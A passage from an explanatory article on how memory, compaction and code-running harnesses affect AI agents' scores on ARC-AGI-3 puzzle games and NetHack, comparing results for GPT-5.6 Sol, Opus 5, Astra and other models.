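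OpenAI changed both. It kept the private reasoning from one action to the next, and it used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, instead of dropping old material. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the foundation's average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is unfair because Opus 5's score comes from the harder semi-private games. In a reply reported in the article, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every customer, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the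 Standard harness carries forward the notes a model selects, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

Other researchers have tested Sol on the same 25 games with more elaborate software. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports a result from a harness where the agent keeps memories and builds a model of each game in code. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran Sol as a coding agent, both with plain-text notes and with a game simulator that the agent had to write and check.

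| What GPT-5.6 Sol had | Score on the public games | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Past moves and brief notes, with the oldest dropped | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| Its earlier reasoning and a summary of older moves | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Stored memories and a model of the game in code | 85.1% | *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* |
| Files, code and text notes | 96.0% | Rodionov |
| Files, code and a simulator checked against past moves | 98.8% | Rodionov |

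The step from 13.3% to 38.3% is the clearest evidence about memory, because OpenAI changed only what the model could remember. If Sol had been unable to plan, keeping its old plans would hardly have helped. The later steps are harder to interpret. An agent that can run code can search its history exactly, but it can also use a program to find the route to the goal, which replaces some of its own planning. The harnesses also differ in many other ways.

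Fox and colleagues tested which parts of the software helped. With the complete log, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% if it could only read files, 27.2% if it could also search them for patterns, and 38.3% if it could also run Python. The agent therefore needed a good way to search and analyze the log as well as access to it. Letting it write files added only 2.9 points. When the researchers deleted the agent's own files after every turn, its score hardly changed if it had the log (40.7% against 41.2%), but fell from 24.0% to 19.9% if it didn't.

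But a good harness doesn't make up for a weak model. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, used the harness design by Fox and colleagues with three models on the public games. Opus 5 scored between 96.9% and 99.95% in three runs. Opus 4.7 scored 46.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored between 6.8% and 8.4%. The runs differed in their instructions and in how many actions the agent could submit at once, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

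Astra's results help distinguish the effect of memory from the effect of reasoning effort. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. In the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 35.2% with none. With reasoning turned off, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the 61-point difference at that setting presumably comes from how the harness handles the history of the game. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, partly because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

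The Standard harness also tests whether a model can plan around a weakness. The model forgets whatever it doesn't write down, so it has to predict what it will need later and write usable notes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could barely do this in March, if they understood the games at all. Astra did it well enough to score 62.7%, but its near-perfect score with better memory suggests that its notes still left out a lot. Astra didn't come up with the workaround itself, though, since the harness is designed around carrying notes forward.

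### What the successful agents wrote down

Astra kept unusually compact notes, inventing a shorthand for each game that the foundation compares to algebra. In s5i5, a game with extendable coloured parts, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each operation, or the player's position, direction and load at a given turn. Notes like these preserve the plan as well as the current state, which Sol had lost between moves.

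In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people for a long time, even after they could solve the games. It now finds that a frontier model tends either not to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. Trial and error in the game does not easily explain Astra's efficiency. An agent that takes half as many actions as a person must be getting more out of each one by working out consequences before it moves.

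The foundation gave Astra a sandbox for running code, using the harness by Fox and colleagues, and Astra wrote its own tools. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a way through, then added programs to model combat rules, model patrolling guards, and compare its predictions with what happened. An agent like this can make most of its mistakes in a simulation, where they don't affect the real game. The human testers had no such tools, so these results reflect Astra and its software together.

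Rodionov tested whether agents need a simulator of this kind. All four versions of the agent could run code, but one only had to keep a written description of the game, while another also had to maintain a working simulator. Requiring a simulator changed the score by −0.6, +4.1, −7.7 and −2.8 points in four tests with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The best version in every test also regularly simplified its simulator and checked that it reproduced all past observations, but it used about two to three times as many tokens as the written-description version. A stronger model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than any of these requirements. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the written-description version finished all 183 public levels in 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human total.

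So an explicit simulator helps somewhat, but a strong model can do without one. It may still need to plan, and it may do this by predicting the results of moves in its written reasoning or by writing a short program when needed.

Even good agents sometimes got stuck on one idea. In one game, GPT-5.5 scored 4.8% with the checked simulator but 90.6% with text notes at the same settings. In another run, which Rodionov discarded for technical reasons, the agent took 1,008 actions to solve a first level that takes people 61. Rodionov later added a prompt that told agents that kept failing to look for overlooked evidence and try a different theory. The score with GPT-5.5 rose from 74.8% to 82.0%, but Rodionov had also made the game software faster, so the prompt may not explain the whole gain. If it does, the agent could find a better idea but didn't recognize when it needed one.

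### How beliefs changed between levels

Wu and colleagues read the files that agents wrote to see how the agents corrected themselves. At each new level, an agent had to decide which of its beliefs were rules of the game and which had been true only of the last level. The agents abandoned 74% of the programs they had written before a level ended. They rewrote most of the others, usually keeping the parts about general rules and replacing the parts about the layout.

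The worst errors came from relying on facts that were no longer true. In the game m0r0, the player brings two markers together. The direction that does this in level 4 is reversed in level 5 and reversed again in level 6. All three runs with Opus 5 carried the old direction into level 5 and failed at first. In two of the runs, the agent then rewrote its program to require the direction as an input each time. At level 6, it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, the agent only changed the stored value, so it made the same mistake at level 6.

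The rewritten program is a small example of planning around a weakness. The agent had learned that it couldn't rely on this belief, and prepared to test it at the next level. But the run that repeated the mistake scored highest overall of the three, at 99.95%, so failing to anticipate the reversal barely lowered its score.

The agents were much less tidy in their notes, where they added new entries but never fixed old ones. In a game called wa30, the agent first wrote that the player occupied two cells, then added a correction saying it occupied one, and 80 actions later went back to two. Both claims stayed in the file, with nothing to mark either as wrong. These agents could check a doubtful claim against the harness's complete, read-only log, unlike the small model that was misled by a false note in one of Hu's Pokémon runs.

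### Whether the skill extends beyond these games

Developers may have trained their models on similar games. Opus 5 scored about 20 times as high on ARC-AGI-3 as Opus 4.8 had less than two months earlier, and it was developed after the benchmark's format became public. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credits strong logical reasoning and notes that the model finished five public games no other model had completed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 roughly tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

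Ning thinks the pattern fits training on this kind of game. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game may be an isolated case, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite its much lower overall score. Ning and Kamradt agree that Opus 5 improved on Witness as a whole. Memorizing the public games can't explain high scores on the semi-private ones, which the foundation designed to have different mechanics. But practice on many invented games could teach a model useful habits, such as testing each key once and writing down what it does. Those habits would help the model learn new games, but might be of little use outside them.

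The games also meet most of the conditions for trial and error. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, the goal is fixed, and the picture shows the effect of each move at once. A player can undo moves in some games and restart a level in all of them. The main thing missing is a sign of partial progress, since only finishing a level confirms that the player was right. The foundation warns that these closed, predictable games don't represent the complexity of the real world. A perfect score therefore shows that a model can form and correct theories when evidence is easy to get and mistakes aren't permanent, but not that it would notice in time that an action was irreversible. Apart from forgetting, a model doesn't need to know its own weaknesses to play the games.

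In NetHack, an old dungeon game, mistakes are much harder to recover from. The map is partly random, a single game can take more than 10,000 actions, and death ends it for good. Runs are usually scored by the estimated chance that a person who had got that far would go on to win. Fox and colleagues got 25.7% from GPT-5.6 in a first game with their log, while the best published run by another group, one by Astra, scored 20.6%.

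The researchers then let agents play five games in a row with the same random seed. GPT-5.6's best score of the five averaged 24.5% when it could search a log of its earlier games and 13.5% when it had no log. Taking the best of five would raise both averages even without learning, but the gap between them suggests that the agent learned from its deaths. It could apply what it learned only because the researchers gave it another game. NetHack is also longer and more random than the ARC-AGI-3 games, so permanent death can't be the whole reason that NetHack scores are so much lower.
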